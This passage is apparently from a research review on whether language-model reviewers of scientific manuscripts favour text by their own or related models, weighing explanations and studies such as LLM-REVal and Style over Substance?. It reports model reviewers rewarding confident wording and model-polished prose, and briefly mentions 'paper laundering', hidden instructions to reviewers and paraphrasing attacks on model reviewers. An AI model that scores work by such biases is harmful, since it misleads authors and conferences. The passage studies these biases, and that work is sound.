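The predictability explanation also implies that authorship labels have almost no effect, because a label barely changes the probabilities of the words that follow. But unusual notation or an unusual idea should lower a paper's score, even if Claude Opus wrote it. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) offers a sign of this in its comparison of GPT-4's and experts' ratings of summaries. GPT-4 favoured low-perplexity summaries more strongly than the experts did. Its ratings also fell as the perplexity of the source document rose, while the experts' ratings did not. The summariser hadn't written the source, so GPT-4 seems to have marked summaries down partly for their subject.

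If recognition causes the preference, Claude Opus should give its own paper a bonus only when it recognizes it, and should give Sonnet's paper the bonus if it mistakes that paper for its own. A false authorship label should also move the bonus, as labels did for stories and research proposals.

Anonymous review removes authors' names, but a paper may still disclose which model helped to write it. Żatuchin, for example, states that he used Claude for grammar and language editing. If a Claude reviewer favours work that it takes to be its own, changing "Claude" to "ChatGPT" in that statement should lower the paper's score.

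A shared style should help all three model-written papers about equally and the polished paper somewhat less. A GPT or Gemini reviewer would give much the same bonuses, so a conference would gain little by choosing a reviewer from a different company than the model that wrote the paper. This fits a study by Wu, Zhong and colleagues, cited by Żatuchin, that worked out rules for which web pages Gemini, GPT and Claude favour. Between 79% and 84% of the rules were common to all three. However, the study covered web pages rather than manuscripts, and a rule that favours clear organisation may reflect quality rather than a shared style.

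Habits learned from reward models should benefit any manuscript with the favoured features, whoever wrote it. If Claude Opus has learned to reward confident claims, a confident manuscript by a human gains as much as a confident one by a model, and a model's manuscript loses its advantage if it hedges. The five papers can't separate this explanation from shared style, because model-written manuscripts will usually have both the style and the features.

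For *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, once in more confident wording and once in more cautious wording, with instructions to leave the scientific content alone. The same model wrote both versions, so a general preference for model-written text can't explain a difference between their scores. The originals had 1.5 hedges per 1,000 words, the confident versions 0.8 and the cautious versions 13.6, so the design mainly tests whether hedging lowers scores.

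If shared beliefs explain the preference, the reviewer should favour ideas that it would have proposed. The polished paper would gain nothing, because its idea still came from a person. The GPT paper would gain a little, the Sonnet paper more and the Opus paper most, since related models probably agree more often. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* found that judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of the relationship remained after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy.

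The pattern should change if the three models write up the person's study instead of devising their own. All five papers would then contain the same idea and results, so shared beliefs would give none of them an advantage, but a shared style would still favour the model-written ones.

Finally, a reviewer that can't tell which papers are good should give all five the same average score, with random variation around it. As with short answers, this uncertainty can look like bias when the papers differ in quality. This is a risk in peer review, because *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) found that ratings in fully model-written reviews were too close together to separate good papers from bad ones.

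The table gives the predictions for a Claude Opus reviewer. A zero means the same average score as the person's paper, and more plus signs mean a larger bonus:

| Explanation | Polished by GPT | GPT's paper | Claude Sonnet's paper | Claude Opus's paper | False label naming Opus as author | Distinctive sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictability | + | ++ | +++ | ++++ | Almost no effect | Unusual notation and ideas lose points |
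| Recognition | 0 | 0 | 0 | + | Bonus follows the label | Papers that Opus mistakes for its own gain too |
| Shared style | + | ++ | ++ | ++ | No effect | Reviewers from all families give similar bonuses |
| Reward habits | + | ++ | ++ | ++ | No effect | Human papers with the same features gain as much |
| Shared beliefs | 0 | + | ++ | +++ | No effect | The bonus survives rewording |
| Uncertainty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No effect | Repeated reviews of one paper disagree |

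### The same premium from two causes

An experiment with several reviewers can still mislead if it reports only the own-model premium. The table below shows hypothetical scores from three reviewers under two of the explanations. Without bias, Claude Opus would give every paper 5.0, the more lenient Claude Sonnet would give 5.5, and the stricter GPT model would give 4.5.

If predictability explains the preference, a model-written paper would gain 0.8 points from the model that wrote it, 0.6 from a related model and 0.3 from a model of another family. Polishing a paper with GPT would add 0.4 points from the GPT reviewer and 0.2 from the others. If recognition explains the preference, each reviewer would add 0.4 points to its own paper and nothing to the rest.

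| Paper | Predictability: Opus | Predictability: Sonnet | Predictability: GPT | Recognition: Opus | Recognition: Sonnet | Recognition: GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 5.0 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Person, polished by GPT | 5.2 | 5.7 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Claude Opus | 5.8 | 6.1 | 4.8 | 5.4 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet | 5.6 | 6.3 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 4.5 |
| GPT | 5.3 | 5.8 | 5.3 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 4.9 |

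For the three model-written papers, the additive model gives an own-model premium of 0.4 under both explanations, so a researcher can't use the premium to tell which explanation is right. Under predictability, the reviewers' scores average 5.8 for their own papers and 5.4 for the other models' papers. Under recognition, the averages are 5.4 and 5.0.

Predictability and recognition make different predictions for the other cells. Sonnet should score the Opus paper 0.6 points higher than the person's paper if predictability explains the preference, but no higher if recognition does. The GPT reviewer should also favour the Opus paper only if predictability is the explanation.

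These cells also show what would happen if a conference stopped Claude Opus from reviewing its own paper. If recognition causes the bonus, switching to any other reviewer would remove it entirely. If predictability causes it, Sonnet would still add 0.6 points and GPT 0.3. If shared style causes it, no change of reviewer would reduce it.

### How manuscripts differ from short answers

Manuscripts are much longer than the texts in most experiments on self-preference, so small changes in wording barely affect their perplexity. In the earlier example, replacing two words in a 30-token explanation raised its perplexity from 2.5 to 3.2. The same two replacements in a 10,000-token paper would raise it from 2.500 to about 2.502. Researchers would need about 670 such replacements to raise the paper's perplexity to 3.2, which might also change the science.

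Longer texts contain more clues to their author, but a reviewer may not recognize the author any better. Bai and colleagues' models were less accurate on texts of 500 words than on texts of 100. Mistakes are also harder to find in a long paper, and a reviewer that misses them has to rely more on its general impression.

Another difference is that a single manuscript often mixes human and model writing. A person may do the study, write the methods alone and have a model polish the introduction. Even a rewrite of a whole paper can leave much of the text intact. In the rewrites by Macharla Vasu and colleagues, between 57% and 80% of the sentences they could match were identical to the originals.

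In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) varied how much of a human paper a model had polished, paragraph by paragraph. The reviewer's scores rose with the polished share. Predictability and shared style both predict this steady rise. Recognition predicts little change until the text sounds enough like the reviewer's own writing, then a jump, but only if the reviewer's own model did the polishing. Shared beliefs predict no change if the polishing leaves the ideas alone.

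### Technical content and perplexity

A manuscript's perplexity depends heavily on its subject. Suppose a tenth of a paper's tokens are technical terms, numbers and symbols to which the reviewer gives a probability of 0.02 each, and the rest are ordinary words with a probability of 0.5. The perplexity is about 2.8. If polishing raises the probability of each ordinary word to 0.55, the perplexity falls to about 2.5. An unpolished paper on a more technical subject, with 15% of its tokens in the technical group, has a perplexity of about 3.2. In this example, the difference in subject changes the perplexity more than polishing does.

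Real papers seem to follow this pattern. Zhang and Evans (2025), in *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact*, measured the perplexity of more than two million abstracts with five open models. In one abstract about how liquids turn into glass, Llama 3 8B gave the first token of "distortions-sensitive" a probability of about two in a million. Replacing words in the abstracts with synonyms changed the perplexity by less than half a standard deviation, which the researchers take as evidence that perplexity mainly reflects a paper's meaning. Half a standard deviation could still matter when a reviewer compares two versions of the same paper, because both have the same meaning.

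The models also ranked the papers almost identically by perplexity, with rank correlations of at least 0.93. If perplexity drives the scores, model reviewers from different companies should favour and penalise many of the same papers, much as they would if they shared a taste in style. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to compare human papers that differ in how unusual their ideas are, because a shared taste in style predicts no penalty for an unusual idea in ordinary prose.

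Such a penalty would harm science. In Zhang and Evans's data, papers that a panel of scientists had called surprising had an average perplexity of 13.2 under Llama 3 8B, compared with 9.1 for papers the panel called unsurprising. Award-winning conference papers also had higher perplexity than the rest. But retracted papers had high perplexity too, averaging 12.1 compared with 9.2 for research articles in general. A reviewer that favoured predictable papers would therefore mark down some of the best work as well as some of the worst.

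Across 8,005 conference papers, human reviewers gave slightly higher ratings to papers with higher perplexity, though the correlation was as low as 0.03 for some of the models used to measure perplexity. If a reviewer model's ratings fell with perplexity on the same papers, that would be good evidence for the predictability explanation, because the model would be favoring predictable text that people rate slightly lower. The study used only abstracts, so the results could differ for full papers, which include equations and tables.

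### Single scores and unchecked claims

Reviewer models usually score one manuscript at a time, which probably makes it harder for them to recognize their own writing. Pombal and colleagues found much stronger self-preference when judges compared two answers than when they assessed one at a time. They suggest that direct comparison makes it easier for a judge to spot its own text.

A single score also reflects the reviewer's leniency, which can be far larger than any bonus in the invented grid. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) compared 12 models with human reviewers. Some models overrated papers by as much as 2.43 points, while GPT-5.4 underrated them. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) gave models from three companies the same 300 papers and instructions, and Gemini's scores were systematically higher. A high score from Gemini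 for a paper Gemini wrote therefore means little unless it is compared with Gemini's scores for other papers.

Scores also vary when the same model reviews the same paper again. Macharla Vasu and colleagues had six models review ten papers ten times each. The standard deviation of the scores for one paper ranged from 0.48 points for GPT-5.5 to 1.24 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, on a 1-to-10 scale. If the scores follow a bell curve, two Gemini reviews of the same paper differ by about 1.4 points on average, which is more than any bonus in the grid.

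A single pair of reviews therefore provides almost no evidence about bias. Suppose a reviewer adds 0.2 points to its own model's papers, and researchers collect one review of each of two versions of every paper. If variation between repeated reviews were the only noise, they would need about 90 papers with GPT-5.5 to have an 80% chance of detecting the bonus, and about 600 with Gemini 3.5 Flash. Żatuchin's calculations show a similar limit, since a study of five models like his could have missed a small premium however many trials he ran.

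The last difference is that a model reviewing a manuscript can't check most of its claims. A model judging a maths answer can solve the problem itself, but one that reads "our method reached 84% accuracy" can only assess whether this is plausible, well supported and consistent with the rest of the paper. Human reviewers rarely repeat the experiments either, but they may know from their own work that such a method tends to fail. When a reviewer can't check the evidence, confident wording and agreement with the reviewer's beliefs can affect the score more.

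The papers by Li, Gu and colleagues are an extreme case. Running the experiments would have taken too long, so a model predicted the results and then wrote about them. The numbers are therefore roughly what a language model would predict. Real experiments produce odd failures and results that contradict the hypothesis, so a reviewer that favours familiar claims would find the invented results more convincing. It could then prefer these papers for their content, even if the prose were identical.

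### Links in one chain

More than one of the explanations can be true. Web text and later training give a model its style. That style makes the model's own text predictable to it, and text by similarly trained models fairly predictable. It can also help the model recognise its own writing. Lower perplexity, recognition or both may then raise the score the model gives.

Ackerman and Panickssery's experiments support the link from training to recognition. When texts varied in length, the base version of Llama 3 8B used length to identify its own texts but wrongly associated shorter texts with itself. The assistant version, which had further training, correctly associated longer texts with itself.

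Style's link to perplexity is hard to distinguish from its link to recognition. *From Simulation to Enaction* treats a model's lower uncertainty on its own text as a form of self-recognition, but Wataoka and colleagues' explanation would predict the same lower uncertainty without any recognition.

Statistical controls are harder to interpret if style affects scores through predictability. Suppose a model's style adds 0.5 points to a score, entirely by making the text more predictable. A regression that includes both style and perplexity would attribute the whole 0.5 to perplexity and none to style, even though changing the style would remove the bonus. This could explain why the family effect in *Who Judges Matters* fell after researchers controlled for predictability. If the measure of perplexity is imprecise, the regression will instead attribute some of the 0.5 to style, even though the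 whole effect comes through perplexity.

Rewriting every paper in one neutral style has a related weakness. It removes the distinctive style, narrows the gap in perplexity and hides the author all at once, so if the bonus disappears, any of these changes could be the cause. The test is informative only if the bonus remains, which would suggest that it comes from the ideas in the papers and so from shared beliefs.

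### Changing one link at a time

To separate the links, researchers would have to change one and hold the others fixed. They could raise a paper's perplexity without changing its prose by replacing standard symbols with unusual ones, such as ψ for the learning rate, and defining each one clearly. A lower score from a model would then fit the predictability explanation, since the author's style hasn't changed. Unusual notation also slightly inconveniences people, so human reviewers would have to score both versions to show how much of the penalty is fair.

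Authorship labels change what the reviewer believes about the author and almost nothing else. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* treats its label effects as evidence against the predictability explanation, which it calls familiarity. It also argues that if familiarity mattered, judges should have favoured their own unlabelled selections, since each judge had a distinct pattern of choices. That argument is weaker, because every selection came from the same set of ready-made sentences and may have been about equally predictable word by word.

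The explanations also make different predictions about the reviewer's size. A model's extra certainty about its own text grows with its size, so both predictability and recognition suggest that larger reviewers should show a larger own-model premium. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* found that similarity affected scores more in judges with fewer than 32 billion parameters, so if shared beliefs cause most of the preference, small reviewers should be the most biased. Larger models are also better judges, so a comparison across sizes would need to control for uncertainty, as Roytburg and colleagues did.

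The most useful experiment would separate a paper's ideas from its prose. Researchers could run one study devised by a person and one devised by the reviewing model, then have a person and the model each write up both. If the model rates its own study higher even when a person wrote it up, and human experts don't, the cause is probably shared belief. If it rates its own prose higher even when the study is the person's, the cause lies in style, predictability, recognition or reward habits. The tests with notation, labels and confident wording could narrow it down.

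## What studies of manuscript review show

Several studies of manuscript review carry out parts of that experiment. Some have a reviewer model score whole papers written by people and by models, others rewrite a paper's prose without changing the study it reports, and one analyses papers and reviews from real conferences.

### Whole papers by people and by a model

For *LLM-REVal*, Li and colleagues took 100 human-written papers submitted to ICLR, ten on each of ten topics such as hallucination and code generation. They gave each paper's keywords to a program that produced a new paper on the same subject, using DeepSeek-R1 to come up with the idea and DeepSeek-V3 to write the text.

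DeepSeek-R1 also reviewed the papers. It scored each one from 1 to 10 as three separate reviewers, scored it again in each role after reading replies from simulated authors, and gave a seventh score as area chair. An average of 6 or more counted as acceptance.

The model-written papers averaged 6.21 and the human papers 5.94. When the researchers compared papers with the same keywords, the model's paper scored higher in 66% of cases and the human paper in 26%, with ties in the rest. The reviewer accepted 78% of the model-written papers and 49% of the human ones. The gap in acceptance rates looks much larger than the 0.28-point gap in scores because the two averages lie on either side of the acceptance threshold, so a small bonus moves many papers above it.

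People did not share this preference when Li and colleagues checked 15 of the pairs. Thirteen annotators with graduate-level training in computer science compared the papers without knowing who had written them, and two annotators judged each pair. They chose the human-written paper in 56.7% of their judgments and the model-written paper in 33.3%, although the reviewer model had scored the model-written papers about 0.8 points higher on average.

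However, the researchers had picked the 15 pairs with the largest score differences. These are likely to include the reviewer's worst mistakes, so people might have agreed with it more often on the other 85. Thirty judgments are also very few, and annotators with no preference would produce a split at least as uneven as 17 to 10 about a quarter of the time. The check is therefore evidence that the reviewer overrated these papers, but not that people prefer human papers in general.

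### Content or prose

The two sets of papers differed in both prose and content, since DeepSeek's papers had their own ideas and invented results. The reviewer may have been responding to either difference.

Li and colleagues' polishing experiment helps to separate the two because it was meant to change only the wording of human papers. The papers' average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94 after a model reworded 40% of the text. That gain of 0.25 is almost as large as the original gap of 0.28, so prose alone could account for most of the preference.

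A little of the gain may be due to luck. The polished papers started below the average of 5.94 for all 100 human papers, so they may have been a low-scoring group. A low score is partly bad luck, so a second review will tend to be higher even if the paper hasn't changed. But luck would produce a single jump, whereas the scores rose with the share of polished text, which shared beliefs don't predict either.

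The favoured papers were shorter than the human ones, with shorter sentences and paragraphs, so the preference for length found in some reward models can't be why they were favoured. Length may even hurt a manuscript, because a longer paper gives a reviewer more details to criticise.

Li and colleagues also report that the model-written papers had a more varied vocabulary, with about 43% of their words distinct, compared with 26% in the human papers. Some of that difference comes from length, since longer texts repeat words like "the", "model" and "data" more often. The longer words in the model-written papers are better evidence of a difference in style.

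### Rewriting a paper after its review

In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) told a model to rewrite a paper, giving it the paper's source file and a model-written review. No person checked the result. Reviewer models, including GPT-5.1 and a Claude model, scored the rewritten versions an average of 0.45 points higher than the originals. The researchers call this "paper laundering". Unlike hidden instructions to the reviewer, which conferences forbid, it breaks no current conference rule.

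They describe the changes as stylistic, but the rewriting model had read the review, so it could respond to specific complaints, for instance by explaining an assumption the reviewer had found unclear. Some of the 0.45 points may therefore come from better answers to the reviewer rather than a more attractive style. The average similarity between the rewritten papers did rise by 6.5%, which fits the idea that models pull prose towards a common style.

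*LLM-REVal* shows how much the choice of reviewer can matter in this kind of experiment. DeepSeek-V3 revised 22 model-written papers that DeepSeek-R1 had scored below 6, using DeepSeek-R1's reviews as a guide. Four reviewer models scored the papers before and after:

| Reviewer model | Before revision | After revision | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.79 | 6.09 | +0.30 |
| Qwen3 | 6.01 | 6.20 | +0.19 |
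| GPT-4o | 6.07 | 6.17 | +0.10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 6.10 | 6.10 | 0.00 |

DeepSeek-R1 may have scored the revised papers higher because a related model wrote the revisions. But the revisions also addressed criticisms from its own reviews, and the papers were in the experiment only because it had initially scored them low. The other three reviewers had scored the unrevised papers just above 6, which suggests that some of DeepSeek-R1's low scores were due to chance. Baumann and colleagues chose their papers at random, so chance is a smaller problem for their result.

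*Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Kaneko, 2026) also found that paraphrasing a paper can substantially change a reviewer model's score, according to Macharla Vasu and colleagues.

### The penalty for hedging

For the confident and cautious rewrites in *Style over Substance?*, Claude Opus 5 had no review to respond to. ICLR had accepted half of the 504 papers and rejected the other half. Six reviewer models scored every version separately from 1 to 10. In this table, "accepted" means a score above 4.5:

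| Reviewer model | Confident version scored higher | Cautious version scored higher | Average scores (confident, cautious) | Accepted only when confident | Accepted only when cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 3.62, 3.48 | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 4.58, 4.17 | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 4.74, 4.52 | 15.1% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52% | 9% | 7.24, 6.73 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
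| Qwen3 VL 235B | 36% | 10% | 8.02, 7.71 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GLM 4.7 | 55% | 19% | 6.12, 5.34 | 19.6% | 7.9% |

All six preferred the confident version, and every difference was statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured it about seven times as often as the cautious one, GPT-5.5 about 2.7 times and Gemini 3.5 Flash 1.3 times. The ratio understates Gemini's bias. Its average score moved by 0.22 points, more than GPT-5.5's 0.14, but its scores vary so much between repeated reviews that the cautious version often wins by chance, which pulls the ratio towards 1.

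The reviewers seem to penalize caution more than they reward confidence. Adding hedges such as "may" and "suggests" to the confident versions lowered the scores from Claude Sonnet, GPT-5.5 and Gemini. Removing emphatic words such as "clearly" significantly lowered only Claude Sonnet's scores. Adding emphatic words to the cautious versions also lowered the scores.

Only GPT-5.5 and Gemma rated the confident versions significantly higher than the originals, so an ordinary author would gain little from sounding more certain. All six reviewers scored the cautious versions lower than the originals, by up to about 0.9 points.

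Some of that penalty may be fair. "The method appears to improve accuracy" is a weaker claim than "the method improves accuracy", and a reviewer might reasonably wonder why the author is hesitating. The rewriting may also have changed a little more than tone. An automatic check of factual consistency with the originals gave the cautious versions 0.895 out of 1 and the confident ones 0.965, and the cautious versions' score rose only to 0.935 after the researchers removed the hedges and emphatic words. No human reviewers scored the two versions, so it is unclear how much people would also penalize the cautious ones.

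Claude Opus 5 was told to leave every result and number unchanged, but all six reviewers gave the confident versions higher marks for soundness, significance and evidence. Higher marks for clarity alone would have been easier to defend. The reviewers preferred the confident versions of both accepted and rejected papers, although Gemini's preference was not statistically significant for rejected papers.

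Habits learned from reward models fit these results best among the proposed causes. Recognition and family preference can't explain a difference between two texts by the same author model. Reviewers from several companies also showed the same tendency, which would be expected if their reward models had similar habits. The reviewers could still have learned the habit from web text.

Li and colleagues also found that human papers tended to score lower the more their abstracts used words about problems such as bias, risk and adversarial attacks. Model-written papers showed the opposite trend, and Li and colleagues think this is because they discuss the same problems in a positive tone. About 5% of the human papers never reached a score of 6, even after five rounds of revision, although ICLR reviewers had given them middling scores and ICLR had accepted one of them. These papers may have had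 other weaknesses, so this is weaker evidence than the rewriting experiment.

### Rich vocabulary and long sentences

Macharla Vasu and colleagues also tested whether reviewers favour the English of native speakers. Claude Opus 5 wrote one version of each paper with a wider range of vocabulary and set phrases, and another with a narrower range, as a fluent non-native speaker might write it. Neither version contained grammatical errors.

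This made almost no difference to the overall scores. GPT-5.5 scored the native-style version higher for 17% of papers and lower for 14%. The figures were 19% and 21% for Claude Sonnet, and 33% and 32% for Gemini. Four of the six reviewers gave the native-style version a higher mark for clarity, though, which is arguably where style should count.

The reviewers could evidently detect the difference, even though it had no effect under normal instructions. When the researchers told them to put substantial weight on style, GPT-5.5 preferred the native-style version 6.8 times as often as the other, and Claude Sonnet preferred it 4.3 times as often. But both versions were fluent, so reviewers might still favor an edited draft over a clumsy one.

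It is also a weak test of whether predictability matters. A narrower vocabulary should make text slightly easier to predict, so reviewers that prefer predictable text should favour the non-native version, and none clearly did. But most of the sentences were the same in both versions, so the difference in perplexity over a whole paper was probably tiny.

Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?*, checked whether ChatGPT's scores for research articles rose with stylistic features such as sentence length. The study covered 99,277 articles that British universities had submitted to the Research Excellence Framework, a national assessment of research quality. ChatGPT models scored each article on the assessment's four-point scale from its title and abstract alone.

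For a sample of 500 articles in each of six fields, they could compare ChatGPT's scores with an expert's:

| Field | Correlation of words per sentence with ChatGPT's score | Correlation of words per sentence with the expert's score |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical medicine | 0.306 | 0.150 |
| Public health | 0.233 | 0.071 |
| Allied health professions | 0.239 | 0.077 |
| Psychology | 0.208 | 0.075 |
| Biological sciences | 0.030 | −0.005 |
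| Agriculture | 0.188 | 0.055 |

ChatGPT's scores were more closely related to sentence length than the expert's scores were in every field, although both relationships were weak in biology. Thelwall was the expert in all six fields, so the right-hand column reflects one person's judgment.

Errors in the expert's scores could also create a gap, because random errors weaken any correlation. For such errors to explain the figures for clinical medicine, ChatGPT would have to track the articles' true quality about twice as closely as Thelwall did, which seems unlikely when it read only abstracts. Error is a bigger worry in the full dataset, where scores for individual articles no longer exist, so the researchers gave each article its department's average score. In clinical medicine, the correlation with that average was only 0.039, compared with 0.266 for ChatGPT's scores.

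If ChatGPT does favour long sentences, it is not favouring what people find easy to read. A preference for long sentences also can't explain the results of *LLM-REVal*, where the favoured papers had shorter ones. The two studies agree better on long words. These were more common in DeepSeek's papers, and Kousha and Thelwall found that they were more closely related to ChatGPT's scores than to the expert's. These findings are all correlations, however. Articles with complicated abstracts may also report more complicated research, and a model that reads only the abstract has little else to judge them by.

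### Leniency and preference

Abdulhai and colleagues found that model-written reviews at ICLR 2026 gave higher scores on average than human ones. This shows that the models were lenient, but not that they preferred any kind of paper. Leniency is unfair only if some papers get a lenient reviewer and others don't, whereas a preference raises the scores of some papers more than those of others of the same quality.

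Language models vary widely in how leniently they review papers. When Baumann and colleagues had models review 60 ICLR papers, GPT-5.1 gave an average score of 7.3 and Claude 6.1, compared with 4.3 from human reviewers. Macharla Vasu and colleagues gave every model the same 504 original papers and the same instructions, and average scores ranged from 3.55 for GPT-5.5 to 8.02 for Qwen3 VL. The two GPT models have the same developer, but their averages differ by almost 4 points. The instructions probably matter, since Macharla Vasu and colleagues told reviewers not to give "unwarranted benefit of the doubt".

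The same model can be lenient as a reviewer and strict as an area chair. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o write reviews, which gave papers much higher scores than the human reviews did. When GPT-4o acted as area chair, reading the existing reviews and deciding whether to accept each paper, it recommended accepting 44 of 230 papers, while the conference had accepted 107.

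A lenient reviewer can still tell good papers from bad. Baumann and colleagues tested how well reviewers do this on 8,015 real ICLR papers that had at least one human and one model-written review. Accepted papers had a higher average score than rejected ones 82% of the time for human reviews and 71% for model-written ones, compared with 50% for guessing. But most reviews at the conference were human, so the human averages usually combined more reviews and were less affected by chance. Area chairs may also have given the human reviews more weight in their decisions.

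### Model-assisted reviews of model-assisted papers

Leniency that depends on a paper's quality can be mistaken for preference. Sharma and colleagues encountered this problem when they analyzed more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference. They used word frequencies to estimate how much of each text a model had written, and called a text model-assisted if the estimate was above 15%.

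These are the average ratings at ICLR in 2024 and 2025:

| | Human review | Model-assisted review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human paper | 5.12 | 5.37 | +0.25 |
| Model-assisted paper | 4.15 | 4.78 | +0.63 |

Model-assisted reviews gave higher scores to both kinds of paper, but the increase was 0.38 points larger for model-assisted papers. We would expect this interaction if models favoured each other's writing. It barely changed when the researchers adjusted for the paper's subject (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.53).

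Most of the apparent preference of model-assisted reviews for model-assisted papers disappeared in comparisons of reviews of the same paper. Among 10,945 papers with at least one model-assisted review and one human review, the model-assisted reviews gave scores 0.34 points higher than the human reviews for model-assisted papers and 0.24 points higher for human papers. The interaction, which is the difference between these two gaps, fell to about 0.10 and was no longer clearly distinguishable from zero (p = 0.058). Among accepted ICLR papers, the regression estimate was 0.13, with a confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.39.

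Model-assisted papers benefited more from model-assisted reviews because they were more common among weak papers, and these reviews were lenient towards weak papers whoever had written them. Sharma and colleagues set aside one human review of each paper as a rough measure of its quality. Papers that this review rated 3 or lower got 0.4 to 0.5 points more from model-assisted reviews than from the other human reviews, while strong papers got about the same from both. Model-assisted papers made up 6.2% of the weak group and 2.2% of the strongest.

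The interaction persisted in some analyses. In regressions within each quality group, it was always positive, and it reached about 0.5 and was statistically significant for papers of middling quality. But those regressions compare different papers, and a single review is a noisy measure of quality. When the researchers compared reviews of the same paper within each group, they found differences of +0.04, +0.08, −0.09 and +0.37, none significant. The last figure comes from only 29 model-assisted papers.

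So the large interaction disappears with a good control for paper quality, although a small one might remain. If reworking 40% of a paper adds 0.25 points, as in *LLM-REVal*, and the gain is proportional, reworking 15% would add about 0.09. That is close to the 0.10 that Sharma and colleagues found and could not distinguish from zero. The two studies used very different reviewers, so the match may be a coincidence, but their results do not contradict each other.

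A person who asks a chatbot to tidy a review may still decide the score alone. To remove this human influence, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o write complete reviews of 60 model-assisted and 480 human-written papers from ICLR 2025. GPT-4o rated the model-assisted papers 2.25 points higher than people had and the human-written papers 1.62 points higher, a difference of 0.63 points.

This apparent strong favouritism may arise because GPT-4o gave nearly every paper a 6 or a 7. A reviewer that gave every paper 6.5 would seem 2.3 points kinder to a group that people rate 4.2 and only 1.4 points kinder to a group they rate 5.1, even though it scored both groups the same. Evaluator uncertainty causes the same problem in studies of short answers.

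With accepted papers, the interaction was close to zero at all three conferences (−0.04 at ICLR, +0.03 at NeurIPS and +0.02 at ICML). This is a useful test of self-preference because the researchers based their detector on text by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, so the papers it flagged were the ones that read most like GPT's writing. GPT-4o gave those papers no extra credit. But it scored almost everything 6 or 7, which left little room for a preference to show, so the result can't rule out a small one.

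### Reviewers from the author model's family

The remaining question is whether a reviewer gives a larger bonus to papers by its own model or a relative. On three of the ten topics in *LLM-REVal*, other companies' models also reviewed the human papers and DeepSeek's:

| Reviewer model | Human papers | DeepSeek's papers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.91 | 6.17 | +0.26 |
| GPT-4o | 5.99 | 6.17 | +0.18 |
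| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 5.86 | 6.21 | +0.35 |

All three reviewers favoured DeepSeek's papers, as the shared-style explanation predicts. Predictability, recognition and shared beliefs all predict that DeepSeek-R1, which came up with the ideas, would give the largest bonus, but Gemini gave a larger one. The other two reviewers' bonuses averaged 0.265, almost the same as DeepSeek-R1's. But with three topics and such small differences, the study could easily have missed a modest family preference.

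Macharla Vasu and colleagues' comparison with the original papers offers a second, indirect test. Claude Opus 5 wrote the confident versions, so a Claude reviewer with a family preference should like them more than other reviewers do. Instead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 0.10 points lower than the originals. The changes for the other reviewers were:

- GPT-5.5: +0.07
- Gemini 3.5 Flash: −0.55
- Gemma 3 27B: +0.12
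- Qwen3 VL 235B: no change
- GLM 4.7: −0.16

These five also average −0.10, so Claude Sonnet responded to a related model's prose just as the rest did on average. The test is weak because about 80% of the sentences were unchanged from the original. The rewriting also removed every mention of an appendix. None of the reviewers could see the appendices, but a paper that refers to further proofs or experiments may look more thorough, so removing those mentions could have hidden a small bonus for the prose.

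The result also complicates the case for a shared preference. Light rewriting by a model did not raise scores in general here, but polishing did in *LLM-REVal* and rewriting did in the experiment by Baumann and colleagues. In those two studies, the model was free to improve the paper's wording or answer its reviewer, while Claude Opus 5 was told to change little except the level of confidence. Whether model-written prose scores higher may therefore depend on how much of the text the model changes, and how.

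Language models from different companies seem to judge papers similarly. In data from Baumann and colleagues, model reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.49 with each other and only 0.15 with human scores. The models' reviews of the same paper also resembled each other more than human reviews did. Part of the difference in correlation may arise because human reviewers often disagree among themselves, which limits how closely any other scores can match theirs.

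Neither experiment can establish whether reviewers prefer papers from their own model family, because *LLM-REVal* used papers by a single family and *Style over Substance?* used a single rewriting model. Gemini gave DeepSeek's papers a larger bonus than DeepSeek-R1 did, but this might be because Gemini favors all model-written papers more. If so, DeepSeek-R1's 0.26 bonus could still include a preference for its own family, hidden by its weaker general preference for model-written papers. To find out, researchers would need to include papers by Gemini and check whether each reviewer's bonus is larger for papers from its own family.

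None of these studies has several models review whole manuscripts written by several models. Żatuchin's analysis made this comparison for abstracts, using models from 2024 or earlier, and found no clear tendency for models to rate their own writing higher. The prediction that a reviewer model favours its own family remains untested on complete papers.
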